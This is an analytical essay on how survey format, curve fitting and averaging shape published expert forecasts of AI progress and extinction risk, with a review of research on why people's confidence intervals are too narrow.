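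The graduates first gave the risk of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. In a follow-up survey, the institute showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. It then asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after examples | Percentage answer is higher by a factor of |
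|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

By the second method, the median graduate considered the end of humanity this century fifty times less likely than one person's death by lightning. It is hard to believe that anyone holds this view and also thinks the chance is 5%. Many people probably have only a vague sense that extinction is very unlikely, and choose a number that seems low on the scale they are given. That number might be 5% when they answer in percentages, or one in millions when they see the examples.

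The experiment changed both the scale and the examples, so it can't show which mattered more. In the comments on the institute's announcement, one reader thought odds would lower the answers even with few examples, because people usually see odds used for rare events such as lottery wins. Another suspected the examples were responsible and suggested testing this by showing some people very small probabilities as percentages and others only fairly common events as odds.

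The experiment also doesn't show how experts would respond. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect in the tournament, since most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The first reader replied that a smaller effect could still be large. The tournament's experts gave a median of 3% for extinction caused by AI. If asking for odds lowered that by a factor of 10,000, a much weaker effect than the graduates showed, the answer would be about 1 in 330,000.

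Grace and colleagues accept that something similar might apply to their respondents, though they think quantitative training may reduce it. They also note that researchers who had thought more about AI risk, and so had more practice with small probabilities, gave higher estimates. The median estimate for extinction was 9% among those who had thought a lot about the question and 5% among those who had thought little. This is some evidence against the idea that inexperience inflates the percentages, although worried people may think about the subject more.

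Wording has had only a modest effect on AI researchers' estimates of extinction risk from AI when the answer scale stays the same. The 2023 survey had three versions of its extinction question, all answered in percentages, and the medians were 5% or 10%. When the question asked about AI advances causing extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, 47% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%. That share was 41% when the question added "within the next 100 years" and 51% when it specified that humans would be unable to control the AI. The last version describes only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so its share should not be the highest, but with groups of this size the four-point difference from the general version could be chance.

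Comparing different surveys can make the effects of wording and scale look much larger than they are. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked a version of the general question at a Harvard talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, the median answer among 89 attendees was in the 40–60% bin, compared with 5% for AI researchers in 2023. But the attendees had chosen to come, two years had passed, and the new version included the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. It also replaced a free numerical answer with seven bins. The lowest was "under 5%", so someone who put the risk at 4% and someone who put it at 1 in 30 million would have chosen the same bin.

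### A share of votes reported as a probability

In 2025 a dispute arose over a question in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's recurring survey of AI experts. The question didn't ask for a probability. Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks.

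The survey then asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as "best matching the general level of AI progress". On average, experts predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress and 28% would choose slow progress. The institute first reported these figures as the chances of each scenario.

Bouchard objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning the election, which might be 70% or 90%. To get from one number to the other, we would need to know how the panel will vote in each possible future. Let p be an expert's probability of rapid progress, a the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid, and b the share who would choose it anyway if progress were slower. The expected share is then

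s = pa + (1 − p)b.

titotal works through a similar case. With p = 23%, a = 90% and b = 20%, the expected share is about 36%. The predicted share is sure to equal the probability only if the expert expects the panel to be unanimous and correct, so that a = 100% and b = 0.

The expert's best answer also depends on the scoring. According to titotal, LEAP scores answers by squared error, so the best answer is the expected share, 36%. Under absolute error, it would be 20%, the share in the more likely future. Few respondents probably worked this out during a long survey. David Mathers, one of the forecasters, admitted he had read the question as asking for the chance that a scenario would get the most votes. The published averages may therefore mix estimates of several quantities.

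The institute asked experts to predict the panel's votes because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed. Votes can be counted, so the institute can score the forecasts and reward accurate ones. A commenter on titotal's post added that surveys often ask about other people's answers to encourage honesty. Ezra Karger of the institute said that the error had no large effect on the report's main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence. Still, by 2 December 2025 the institute had changed the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. titotal suggested asking for both the expert's own probability and a prediction that can be scored, which seems the better design.

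Bouchard's original complaint, about the choice of scenarios, remains unresolved. She considered even the slow scenario very ambitious and thought that offering nothing slower could push answers upwards. Connacher Murphy, an author of the report, replied that "best matching" covers progress slower than the slow scenario, and that some participants believed AI had already reached it. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, saw no sign of a large effect in the answers, since respondents didn't treat the slow scenario as a high bar. Bouchard answered, correctly, that you can't learn the effect of a question's wording from only one version of it. Murphy said that LEAP was running its own tests of wording and would publish more on them.

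The vote shares are also a poor measure of spread. An expert who is certain that the panel will split evenly over "rapid" answers 50%. So does an expert who expects a unanimous panel but has no idea which way it will vote, and who is therefore as unsure as possible about the result. The answer doesn't show how uncertain an individual expert is.

Differences between experts shrink too. Suppose two experts expect the panel to vote as in the example above, but one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 90%. Their predicted shares are 27% and 83%, so their disagreement falls from 80 percentage points to 56. Experts who agree about AI can still give different answers if they have different opinions of the panel.

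### Effects on the middle and on the spread

Most of these comparisons are about the centre of the answers, usually a median or a combined 50% date. The experiment with odds could not have measured the width of each person's forecast, because extinction by 2100 either happens or doesn't, so a single probability is the whole forecast. It could have measured disagreement between the graduates, but the medians alone don't show whether they disagreed more on one scale than on the other.

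HLMI and FAOL can be compared more fully, at least among respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for dates. These respondents disagree more about FAOL, where the middle 70% of dates for a 50% chance span a ratio of 10, compared with about 7 for HLMI. But individual forecasts seem narrower for FAOL, with a ratio of 1.75 between the median dates for a 10% and a 50% chance, compared with 4 for HLMI.

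This difference is barely visible in the combined forecasts, which include both formats. In those forecasts, the 50% date is 6 times as far away as the 10% date for HLMI and 6.6 times as far for FAOL.

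## How much of the published spread comes from curve fitting and averaging?

In the published 2023 forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the 50% date is six times as far away as the 10% date, whereas it is four times as far away in the median answers to either question format. Both ratios come from the same respondents' answers, so the difference comes from how analysts summarised those answers.

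The combined forecast comes from fitting a smooth curve to each respondent's answers and then averaging the curves. The curve fitting has flaws but barely affects the combined forecast, and the averaging largely determines how wide it is.

### From three answers to one curve

Respondents typed their answers into text boxes, so Grace and colleagues had to clean them. They changed "2033" to 10 where the question asked for a number of years, and recorded "never" as 100,000,000 years. They dropped about 1,350 of 17,793 answers, mostly because these were incomplete or because the probabilities fell over time.

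They then fitted a gamma distribution to each set of three answers. This is a family of curves with two adjustable numbers. The shape, k, sets how wide the curve is relative to its distance from today, and the scale, θ, stretches it along the time axis. The best curve is the one with the smallest sum of squared errors,

L = Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)²,

where pᵢ are the respondent's three probabilities and qᵢ are the curve's probabilities at the same years.

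A curve with two adjustable numbers can pass through two points but generally not three, though the third sometimes lies close to the curve. For the median HLMI answers of 5, 20 and 50 years, a gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 gives 4.9, 20 and 53 years. But if someone answers 10, 20 and 200 years, the gamma curve with the smallest squared error goes through the first two points and reaches 90% after about 35 years instead of 200.

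This happens because squared error is limited when the curve overshoots a point near the end of the scale. The curve can't exceed 100%, so overshooting a stated 90% adds at most 0.1² = 0.01. Bending the curve towards the third point would add more than that to the squared error at the other two.

Adamczewski found the same pattern in the real answers. In the worst fits, the curve matches two points exactly and completely misses the third, which is always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. This reduced the chance of it taking longer than 150 years from 10% to 0.02%.

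Adamczewski recommends the log loss instead:

L = −Σ[pᵢ log qᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) log(1 − qᵢ)].

The log loss grows without limit as the fitted curve approaches certainty about something the respondent was unsure of. Squared error penalizes turning 90% into 99.98% the same as turning 50% into 60%, while log loss penalizes it about as much as turning 50% into 90%.

Because of the ceiling, the fitted curve can give a date to an answer of "never". Suppose someone gives 10 years for a 10% chance, 50 years for a 50% chance and "never" for 90%. The gamma curve with the smallest squared error again passes through the first two points, and it reaches 90% after about 145 years. This may be why Grace and colleagues found that it made no difference which huge number they used for "never". Misfits of this kind push a curve towards 0% or 100%, which makes respondents look more certain than they said they were.

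Changing the fitting method hardly changes the published forecast. Adamczewski refitted the answers with the log loss, with other standard families of distributions, and with flexible curves that pass through all three points. The combined forecast moved little each time, although the original squared-error fits were extremely poor for more than 15% of respondents. Adamczewski doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small. It is probably partly because most fits were acceptable and averaging dilutes the errors in the rest. If 15% of the curves are ten percentage points too high in some year, they raise the average by only 1.5 points.

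Even when a fitted curve passes through every point an expert states, those points don't determine its tails. Gosling (2018), in *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions*, imagines an expert who states a median of 0 and quartiles of about −0.67 and 0.67. A normal distribution fits these exactly, and so does a Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails. The 99% point is 2.3 on the normal curve and about 21 on the Cauchy curve. Asking for the 10% and 90% points as well doesn't help much if the expert can only judge probabilities to the nearest few percent.

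Gosling proposes showing experts what the fitted curve implies and letting them revise their answers. ESPAI's respondents never saw their curves. The published 80% date for HLMI is 87 years after the survey, but the fixed-year group was asked about dates at most 40 years ahead, so for half the sample the 80% date depends on extrapolation.

### Three ways to average

Suppose expert A puts the 50% date 10 years away and expert B puts it 40 years away. Both have gamma curves with a shape of 4, so they are equally sure in relative terms. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, describe two basic ways to average such curves. Vertical averaging takes the mean of the probabilities at each year. A gives a 93% chance of the event within 20 years and B gives 11%, so the average is 52%. Horizontal averaging takes the mean of the years at each probability.

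| Forecast | 10% | 50% | 90% | 90% date divided by 10% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 4.8 years | 10 years | 18 years | 3.8 |
| Expert B | 19 years | 40 years | 73 years | 3.8 |
| Mean of probabilities | 6.2 years | 18.5 years | 60 years | 9.7 |
| Mean of years | 12 years | 25 years | 46 years | 3.8 |

ESPAI's published forecasts use the mean of probabilities, which in this example gives a forecast with a ratio more than twice that of either expert. The mean of years keeps the experts' relative width, but it doesn't work for ESPAI because a single "never" recorded as 100,000,000 years would outweigh all the other answers.

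The median is less sensitive to such answers. With two experts the median equals the mean, so we add a third, C, whose dates are 9.5, 20 and 36 years, twice as far away as A's. C's curve lies between the other two at every year, so it is the median forecast, with a ratio of 3.8. The mean of the three experts' probabilities gives 7, 19 and 53 years, a ratio of 7.5. The median curve doesn't show that the experts disagree, with 50% dates that run from 10 to 40 years.

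Adamczewski suspected, but had no proof, that taking the median over probabilities gives the same result as taking it over years. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* had already shown this under certain conditions.

For the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues instead took the median of all the respondents' shapes and, separately, the median of all their scales, and drew the gamma curve with those two values. For A, B and C, this again gives C's curve. But when shapes differ, the result may not resemble anyone's forecast. For example, if three experts have shapes of 2, 3 and 10 and scales of 3, 20 and 4 years, their 50% dates are about 5, 53 and 39 years away, but the curve with the median shape (3) and the median scale (4) reaches 50% after about 11 years.

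### Disagreement turned into width

The law of total variance shows exactly how much width comes from disagreement when analysts average probabilities:

variance of the combined forecast = average of the experts' variances + variance of the experts' means.

The first term on the right measures the width of the individual forecasts, and the second measures the disagreement between them. For A and B, the average variance is 252 and the variance of the means is 267, so slightly more than half of the total comes from disagreement. The standard deviation of the combined forecast is 23 years.

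If both experts' standard deviations are halved, the first term falls to 63 but the second stays at 267, so the combined standard deviation only drops to 18 years. A panel of badly overprecise experts can therefore produce a forecast that seems suitably uncertain, as long as their individual forecasts center on different dates.

Variance is an awkward measure of spread for AI timelines because a few enormous answers dominate it. Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, shows that the same split works for many other measures. ("Linear pool" is statisticians' term for the mean of probabilities.) One such measure is half the average distance between two dates drawn at random from the forecast. Extreme dates influence it less than they influence variance because it doesn't square the distances.

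The added width is a fault if the experts are calibrated, meaning that things they call 80% likely happen 80% of the time. Krüger proves that a linear pool of calibrated forecasts is underconfident, by an amount that depends on how much the forecasts disagree. If the experts are overconfident, the extra width may correct for it. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, credits Hora with showing in 2004 that the pool can then be better calibrated than its members.

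Taylor and Meng report that averaging years worked better in surveys of professional economic forecasters, but averaging probabilities was noticeably more accurate in a collection of studies that asked experts for their judgment. They propose averaging at an angle between the two and choosing the angle from past data. According to *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025), forecasters also usually estimate the weights in a linear pool from earlier forecasts and outcomes. Weather services have thousands of earlier forecasts with known outcomes, but there are none for human-level AI, so the choice between methods has to rest on an opinion about whether AI researchers are overprecise.

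### The effect on the published forecasts

Two teams averaged the 2016 answers differently, so their results can be compared directly. Using the mean of probabilities, Grace and colleagues got a 10% chance of HLMI within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45. Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the data using the median of the parameters and got 16 and 42 years, respectively, for the same probabilities. The 50% date moved by only three years, but the ratio of the longer period to the shorter fell from 5 to 2.6.

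In the 2019 answers, too, the median of the parameters gave a steeper curve than the mean of probabilities, with almost the same 50% date. That curve was also steeper than a smoothed line fitted to the raw answers without assuming a family of curves. Zhang and colleagues had planned to use the mean, but switched because they had seen evidence that the median of the parameters is more accurate, and because it is less sensitive to outliers. They also warn that part of the steepness probably comes from the gamma distribution, which eventually reaches 100% even for respondents who think HLMI may never arrive.

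For the 2023 survey, Adamczewski took the median of the probabilities. The table compares the result with the published curves for HLMI and for full automation of labor (FAOL). (The FAOL dates come from Adamczewski's calculation with the original method. The survey paper puts the 50% date at 2116.)

| Forecast | 20% | 50% | 80% | 80% wait divided by 20% wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, HLMI | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 | 11 |
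| Published, FAOL | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 | 29 |
| Reanalysed, HLMI and FAOL together | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 | 3.2 |

The reanalysed forecast is much narrower, but besides changing the averaging, Adamczewski also merged the answers about HLMI and FAOL, resampling the smaller FAOL group to give both questions equal weight. Merging them explains much of the move in the 50% date from 2047 to 2073.

Merging the questions can't explain why the 80% date is earlier in the reanalysis. The published curves reach 80% for HLMI and 50% for FAOL by 2110, so merging them by the old method would give 65% in that year and put the 80% date after 2110. The reanalysis puts it at 2103, so taking the median must have made it earlier. The later 20% date is harder to attribute, because merging the questions and taking the median both make it later.

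Adamczewski also compared the mean and median curves for HLMI, FAOL and four single occupations, holding everything else constant. In all six cases the median curve started below the mean curve, later overtook it, and was more concentrated overall.

This doesn't make the median the better summary. For FAOL by 2080 or 2100, Adamczewski found one large group of respondents near 0% and another near 100%. When respondents are this divided, the median can rise from low to high within a few decades as the probabilities given by a few people in the middle move from low to high. The steep curve then shows when the majority shifts, and perhaps no single respondent is that sure FAOL will arrive in those decades. Adamczewski rates the switch to the median as high-impact and has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement.

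Another option is the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme forecasts. For forecasts of 0.1% and 10% it gives 1%, while the ordinary mean gives about 5%. It works poorly on the ESPAI data because many fitted curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100% in a given year, and a single zero makes the whole result zero. Capping the extreme values avoids this, but the result then depends heavily on where the analyst sets the cap. The ordinary mean resembles a geometric mean with forecasts capped at 10% and 90%. Adamczewski finds that hard to defend when the survey itself asked for the dates by which respondents saw a 10% and a 90% chance.

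### Two formats in one curve

In 2016, Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance on which format gives more accurate forecasts, so they averaged over both. The later surveys did the same. In 2023, 875 people answered the HLMI question with fixed probabilities and 837 with fixed years, so the two formats had nearly equal weight.

Fixed-year questions roughly double the forecast wait, so pooling the two formats widens the published curve by an amount that doesn't reflect any forecaster's uncertainty. The law of total variance gives a rough estimate of this effect. On a natural logarithmic scale, a factor of two puts each format's centre 0.35 from the overall centre, which adds 0.35², or about 0.12, to the variance. The published curve runs from 8 years at 20% to 87 years at 80%. A bell curve with that range on the logarithmic scale has a variance of about 2, so the format gap accounts for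 around 6% of it. Without the gap, the ratio between the 80% and 20% waits would be about 10 instead of 11.

This estimate assumes that the two formats' curves are equally wide around their own centres, which nobody has established for the tails. Still, it would have to be wrong by a large factor for pooling the formats to be a major source of width. Pooling matters much more for the curve's position. If the formats differed in width but not in position, as they did in the survey about consciousness in AI, the pooled variance would be the average of the two formats' variances.

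### The band around the average

Published ESPAI graphs show a shaded band around the combined curve, labelled a 95% confidence interval. Grace and colleagues calculate it by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a random sample from the real respondents, allowing repeats, and recalculating the average curve. They did this 10,000 times in the 2016 analysis. The band contains the middle 95% of the results for each year on the graph, so it shows how far the average might have moved if different researchers had replied.

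With a large sample, the band is narrow however much respondents disagree. If half of 1,714 respondents said 0% and the other half said 100%, the band would extend only about 2.4 percentage points either side of the average. The HLMI band was narrower in 2023 than in 2022, and Grace and colleagues warn that this is because the sample was larger, not because opinions had converged.

Adamczewski thinks the authors understand the band but that casual readers may not. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire graph. Adamczewski's own graph shades only the middle half of respondents, and the shaded area still runs from a 1% to a 60% chance of automation by 2048, and from 25% to 100% by 2103.

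The bars in the survey papers' timelines of milestones run from the 25% to the 75% date of the combined forecast. Because that forecast is a mean of the respondents' probabilities, the bars include disagreement between respondents as well as each respondent's own uncertainty. The 2016 caption, which says that the bars "represent the uncertainty of survey respondents", is therefore only partly right.

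### Divided or unstable opinion

The shaded range of individual curves shows disagreement most directly, but some of the people in it were answering different questions. Adamczewski concedes in a footnote that "purists" might object to calling it a range of opinion at all. If the same researcher would give one date when asked about tasks and a much later one when asked about occupations, that researcher may not have a settled opinion for others to disagree with. On this view, expert opinion is "undefined or unstable". Grace and colleagues conclude that if seemingly unimportant changes in a question lead to large changes in the answers, even the average answer to any one version is probably not a good guide to the truth.

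Adamczewski replies that researchers should publish the separate results but still need to combine them to produce anything useful, and that scientists routinely combine things that are alike in some ways and different in others. Refusing to combine different questions is also hard to do consistently. Previous analyses kept HLMI and FAOL apart but pooled answers to fixed-year and fixed-probability questions.

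The authors also have a practical reason to supply a single number, since readers will remember only one and will choose it themselves if the authors don't. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles citing the 2023 survey. Seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL, and six of those gave only the HLMI date, which is earlier.

I find this a convincing case for publishing a combined curve, but a less convincing one for describing its range as "substantial disagreement among experts", as Adamczewski recommends. The survey randomly assigned researchers to the HLMI or FAOL question, so the gap between the two groups isn't a disagreement between two camps. Researchers at the late end of the range might have given early forecasts if they had been asked the other question.

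## Why are people's confidence intervals too narrow?

Averaging widens a combined forecast, which helps if the experts' own ranges were too narrow and harms if they weren't. For half a century, psychologists have tested people's ranges on quantities that can be checked, such as city populations, and on forecasts that come due within days or months.

Studies have found that people's ranges are far too narrow. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, report that when people give a range they are supposed to be 90% sure contains the truth, it usually does so only 30–60% of the time. People's ranges are no more accurate for forecasts than for trivia questions. Jain, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Unpacking the Future*, found that 90% intervals for quantities such as future stock prices contained the true value 50–60% of the time.

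People's intervals are also too narrow at lower confidence levels. In one of the earliest studies, Alpert and Raiffa asked business students for 50% intervals, and only about 33% of the true values fell inside them. *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* (Soll, Palley and colleagues, 2023) quotes the two researchers' plea to their subjects: "For heaven's sake, Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!" (A fractile is a quantile.) According to McKenzie and colleagues, later attempts to fix the problem have had only modest success. They also describe a large US manufacturer that planned a new factory around its marketing staff's range for future sales. The range was too narrow, and the factory couldn't meet demand.

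### One question or two

The size of the error depends on how researchers ask for the range. In *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, Soll and Klayman (2004) asked people, mostly university students, questions such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. Some answered a single question by giving a range they were 80% sure contained the right year. Others answered two separate questions, giving a year they were 90% sure was too early and a year they were 90% sure was too late. Both formats ask for an 80% range, so a coherent person would give the same range either way. But the ranges contained the right answer 39% of the time with the single question and 57% of the time with the two separate questions. Also asking for the median reduced overprecision further.

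Soll and Klayman think that separate questions make people search their memories more than once. Someone looking for a low year thinks of reasons the flight might have been early, then has to search again for the high year. Someone asked for a range in a single question can stop after one search.

Carelessness alone can also lower the hit rate, even if people's intervals are the right width on average, because narrowing an interval loses more hits than widening it by the same amount gains. Suppose a person should give 90% intervals of a certain width, but makes half of them 50% too narrow and the other half 50% too wide. If the errors follow a bell curve, the narrow intervals contain the true value 59% of the time and the wide ones 99%, for an average hit rate of 79%.

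To separate this effect from true narrowness, Soll and Klayman calculated the expected error for each interval, assuming a shape for the distribution. They averaged these expected errors over many questions and divided the result by the average actual error. This ratio stays near 1 if the widths are right on average, because intervals that are too wide offset those that are too narrow. For example, if a person's 80% intervals extend 10 years either side of the middle, the expected error is about 6 years on a bell curve. If the actual errors average 15 years, the ratio is about 0.4.

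Random variation accounted for some of the misses, but most occurred because the intervals were truly too narrow. In the worst cases they were only about 40% as wide as they should have been. On a bell curve, an 80% interval that narrow would contain the right answer 39% of the time, which is the hit rate Soll and Klayman found with the single question. By the same calculation, intervals with a hit rate of 57% are a little over 60% as wide as they should be.

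The fixed-probability format in ESPAI asks AI researchers for three separate dates, so it resembles Soll and Klayman's three-question version and avoids the single range question, which produces the most overprecision. Soll and Klayman's participants were still overprecise with two questions, though, so the AI researchers' ranges could well be too narrow.

### Producing an interval and judging one

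The error shrinks much more when people judge a given interval instead of producing their own. Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson (1999) found that overconfidence depends heavily on the format of the question. In *Subjective Probability Intervals*, Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004) compared two tasks given to students. In one, students produced an interval for an unknown quantity, such as the population of a country. In the other, they saw a ready-made interval and judged how likely it was to contain the quantity. Students were strongly overconfident when they produced intervals, but the overconfidence almost disappeared when they judged them.

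The three researchers built a method on this difference. A computer shows an interval, and the person states the probability that it contains the true value. If the target is 90% and the person says 60%, the computer shows a wider interval, and it keeps adjusting the interval until the stated probability reaches the target. The person never has to choose the endpoints of a 90% interval. The method reduced overconfidence, most of all when the computer didn't centre its intervals on the person's best guess.

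People are often less sure of their own intervals than the confidence level they were asked for. Teigen and Jørgensen (2005), in *When 90% Confidence Intervals Are 50% Certain*, ran five experiments, mainly with students, and asked people how sure they were of ranges they had just given. For intervals that were supposed to be 90% certain, the answer could be 50% or less. In other experiments, people who produced ten 90% intervals guessed on average that about six contained the truth. McKenzie and colleagues say these estimates usually fall between the requested level and the actual hit rate, and they note that Önkal and colleagues found this pattern among currency experts as well as novices.

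Teigen and Jørgensen also varied the level of confidence they asked for, but the widths of people's intervals hardly changed. On a bell curve, a 90% interval should be 2.4 times as wide as a 50% interval, and a 99% interval should be 2.2 times as wide as a 75% interval. Because the widths stayed roughly the same, people's 90% intervals looked extremely overconfident and their 50% intervals much less so. People who could choose a range without an assigned level were also less overconfident.

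If AI researchers behave in the same way, the confidence level attached to a published range has little bearing on its width. An expert asked for 80% limits and another asked for 95% limits might give the same two dates, and a reader who took the labels literally would think the first expert was less sure.

### Three explanations

Anchoring, the oldest explanation, fits only some of the evidence. The idea is that people start from a best guess and adjust outwards to find the two ends of their interval, but stop too soon. McKenzie and colleagues note that the middles of people's intervals lie close to their best guesses, and Winman and colleagues' method worked better when the computer avoided the best guess. But if people are anchored to a best guess, asking for it should make their intervals narrower, or at least no wider, and Soll and Klayman found instead that asking for a median made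 people less overprecise. Anchoring also doesn't explain why the same people doubt their intervals a few minutes later.

Juslin, Winman and Hansson proposed a different mechanism, the naive sampling model. To estimate the population of an unfamiliar country, a person recalls a few similar countries whose populations they roughly know. They then treat this small sample as if it showed the full variety of such countries. If someone remembers n cases, and the unknown value is like another random draw from the same group, the chance that it falls between the smallest and the largest remembered value is

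(n − 1)/(n + 1).

The range of a small sample is nearly always narrower than the range of the group it came from. On average, the range of three remembered cases covers 50% of the group and the range of four covers 60%, close to the hit rates in the experiments. A person would have to recall 19 cases for the remembered range to be a 90% interval. Small samples are much less of a problem when people judge the probability of a given interval. If two out of four remembered countries have between 20 and 60 million people, the person says 50%. Another sample might have given 25% or 75%, but these errors cancel out over many questions because the share of a random sample inside a fixed interval is right on average.

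Further experiments by the same researchers fit this account. Practice quickly improved people's judgments of ready-made intervals but hardly helped them produce better ones, and people with better short-term memory produced less overconfident intervals. The model explains less well why Teigen and Jørgensen found that 50% intervals were hardly narrower than 90% intervals. Someone with four cases in mind could use the full range for a 90% interval but should leave out the extremes for a 50% interval, which would make it considerably narrower.

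The third explanation is that people prefer a useful answer to a safe one. McKenzie and colleagues give the example of a house that sells for $525,000. One person had estimated $480,000–$520,000 and another $200,000–$800,000. Only the second range contains the price, but many people would prefer the first. Yaniv and Foster found in experiments that people care about informativeness as well as accuracy, both when they give ranges and when they judge other people's.

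This preference for informative ranges explains why the requested level of confidence makes so little difference. People give a range that would be helpful in conversation and pay little attention to the unfamiliar words "90% confidence". The preference also explains why they doubt their ranges afterwards. When they are asked how many of their ten intervals are right, "six" is as informative as "nine", so they have no reason to exaggerate. Asking separately for the low and high ends also weakens the temptation to give a narrow range, because each answer is a single number and no number is more precise than another.

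But even then the hit rate was 57% instead of 80%, so some of the narrowness must have another cause. Soll, Palley and colleagues found more evidence of this in three experiments about everyday quantities such as commuting times, house values and temperatures. They used the SPIES method, in which people assign a probability to every bin of the range, so participants couldn't make their answers more helpful by leaving parts of the range out. The participants' distributions were still too narrow.

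These experiments suggest that the other cause might be that people don't widen their forecasts enough to reflect what they don't know. For example, the commuting time of a randomly chosen worker in Philadelphia is uncertain because commutes vary, and also because most people don't know the average commute there. A good forecast has to include both sources of uncertainty. Participants' distributions were about as spread out as real commuting times, houses and temperatures, but weren't wide enough to cover their own ignorance as well. Participants knew that they lacked knowledge but didn't know how to turn this into a wider distribution.

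The variances of the two sources of uncertainty add. If commutes have a standard deviation of 10 minutes and a person's guess at the average is typically off by 10 minutes too, the forecast needs a standard deviation of about 14 minutes. If they use 10 instead, their 80% intervals will contain the actual commute only 64% of the time, even though they have the spread of commutes exactly right.

A model of AI progress can show how the forecast date varies with chance and uncertain inputs, but its output won't include the possibility that the model itself is wrong unless somebody adds it. Lifland made this kind of adjustment when he moved the model's 90% date for the Automated Coder later.

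None of the three explanations accounts for all the results. The preference for informative answers fits the results on confidence levels and later doubts best, and small samples fit the difference between producing and judging intervals. Anchoring has the least support. The first two could easily both apply, with a person recalling too few cases and then reporting a range that sounds reasonable.

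### Are people really overconfident?

If people give narrow ranges because they want to be helpful, their beliefs may be much less overconfident than their answers. Everyday speech gives some support for this explanation. It would be strange for a guest who expects to arrive at about half past five to say "between five and eight", even if that is their honest 90% range. Giving up some accuracy to be more informative is sensible most of the time, and people bring the habit into the laboratory.

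Other ways of measuring confidence also show less overconfidence than intervals do. When people answer questions and say how sure they are of each answer, they tend to be overconfident on hard tests but underconfident on easy ones. When they are asked for intervals, they are almost never underconfident. If people just had too much faith in their own knowledge, the method of asking shouldn't make so much difference. *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration* notes that some researchers, including Glaser, Langer and Weber, doubt whether the overconfidence exists at all, because studies pool answers to many questions. But it also lists studies that found overconfidence in forecasts of real quantities.

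The evidence is also weak on incentives, because most experiments don't pay people for giving good intervals. Paying them whenever the interval contains the true value would encourage enormous ranges, so a better rule penalizes both width and misses. For a 90% interval, the penalty is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the true value falls outside the interval. Raising the low end slightly reduces the width penalty by one point per unit, but adds 20 points per unit if the true value is below the low end. Raising it therefore lowers the expected penalty only while the chance of a value below the low end is under 5%. The same holds at the high end, so the best strategy is to leave 5% on each side, which is the interval the researcher wanted. If people who understood this rule and had good money at stake still gave narrow ranges, a wish to be helpful would be a poor explanation.

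Misreading an unusual question is understandable, but the researchers did ask for 90% intervals, and someone who plans a factory or a safety policy around intervals that are too narrow will still be misled. Soll, Palley and colleagues' results also suggest that misreading is only part of the problem. For people who use AI forecasts, the cause matters mainly because it affects the choice of remedy. Rewording can fix a misread question, but people who don't know how to express their ignorance probably need a different method, or training.

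### Experts give better intervals, but not more reliable ones

Most of the experiments so far asked students or other laypeople about facts they had little reason to know, such as the population of Thailand. Professionals might do better in their own fields. McKenzie and colleagues tested this with 43 information technology (IT) professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD). Everyone gave 90% intervals for 20 facts about the IT industry and 20 about UCSD, so each group was expert on a different half of the questions. This design keeps differences in age or education between the groups from being mistaken for an effect of expertise.

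On questions about percentages, experts' ranges contained the true answer 44% of the time and novices' ranges 41%, which was not a significant difference. Experts' ranges were centered closer to the truth, which should have raised their hit rate, but they were also narrower, which lowered it again. On questions about quantities, such as the number of undergraduates, experts did slightly better, at 43% against 36%. McKenzie and colleagues suspect this was because students had trouble with the very large figures in the IT questions, which averaged over 27 billion.

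Another 136 students then predicted the results for the percentage questions. They expected a hit rate of 48% for novices, which was close, and 75% for experts, which was 31 percentage points too high. So people may trust experts' ranges too much, even when they know that experts aren't perfect.

McKenzie and colleagues also review three earlier studies of professionals' intervals, by Russo and Schoemaker (1992), Önkal and colleagues (2003) and Tomassini and colleagues (1982).

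| Study | Participants | Subject | Stated confidence | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russo and Schoemaker | Advertising, oil and money-management professionals | Their own industries | 90% or 95% | Typically 40–60% |
| Önkal and colleagues | Currency experts and well-informed novices | Exchange rates a day and a week ahead | 90% | 40–56% |
| McKenzie and colleagues | IT professionals and students, each on their own subject | IT industry and UCSD | 90% | 43–44% |
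| Tomassini and colleagues | Auditors | Account balances | 98% | 93% |

The auditors are the exception, and were even somewhat underconfident at the 50% and 80% levels. However, the experimenters had given them detailed training in probability distributions and let them revise their answers, and there was no group of novices for comparison. They were also estimating something auditors deal with all the time, whereas the IT professionals knew their industry but didn't normally estimate its statistics.

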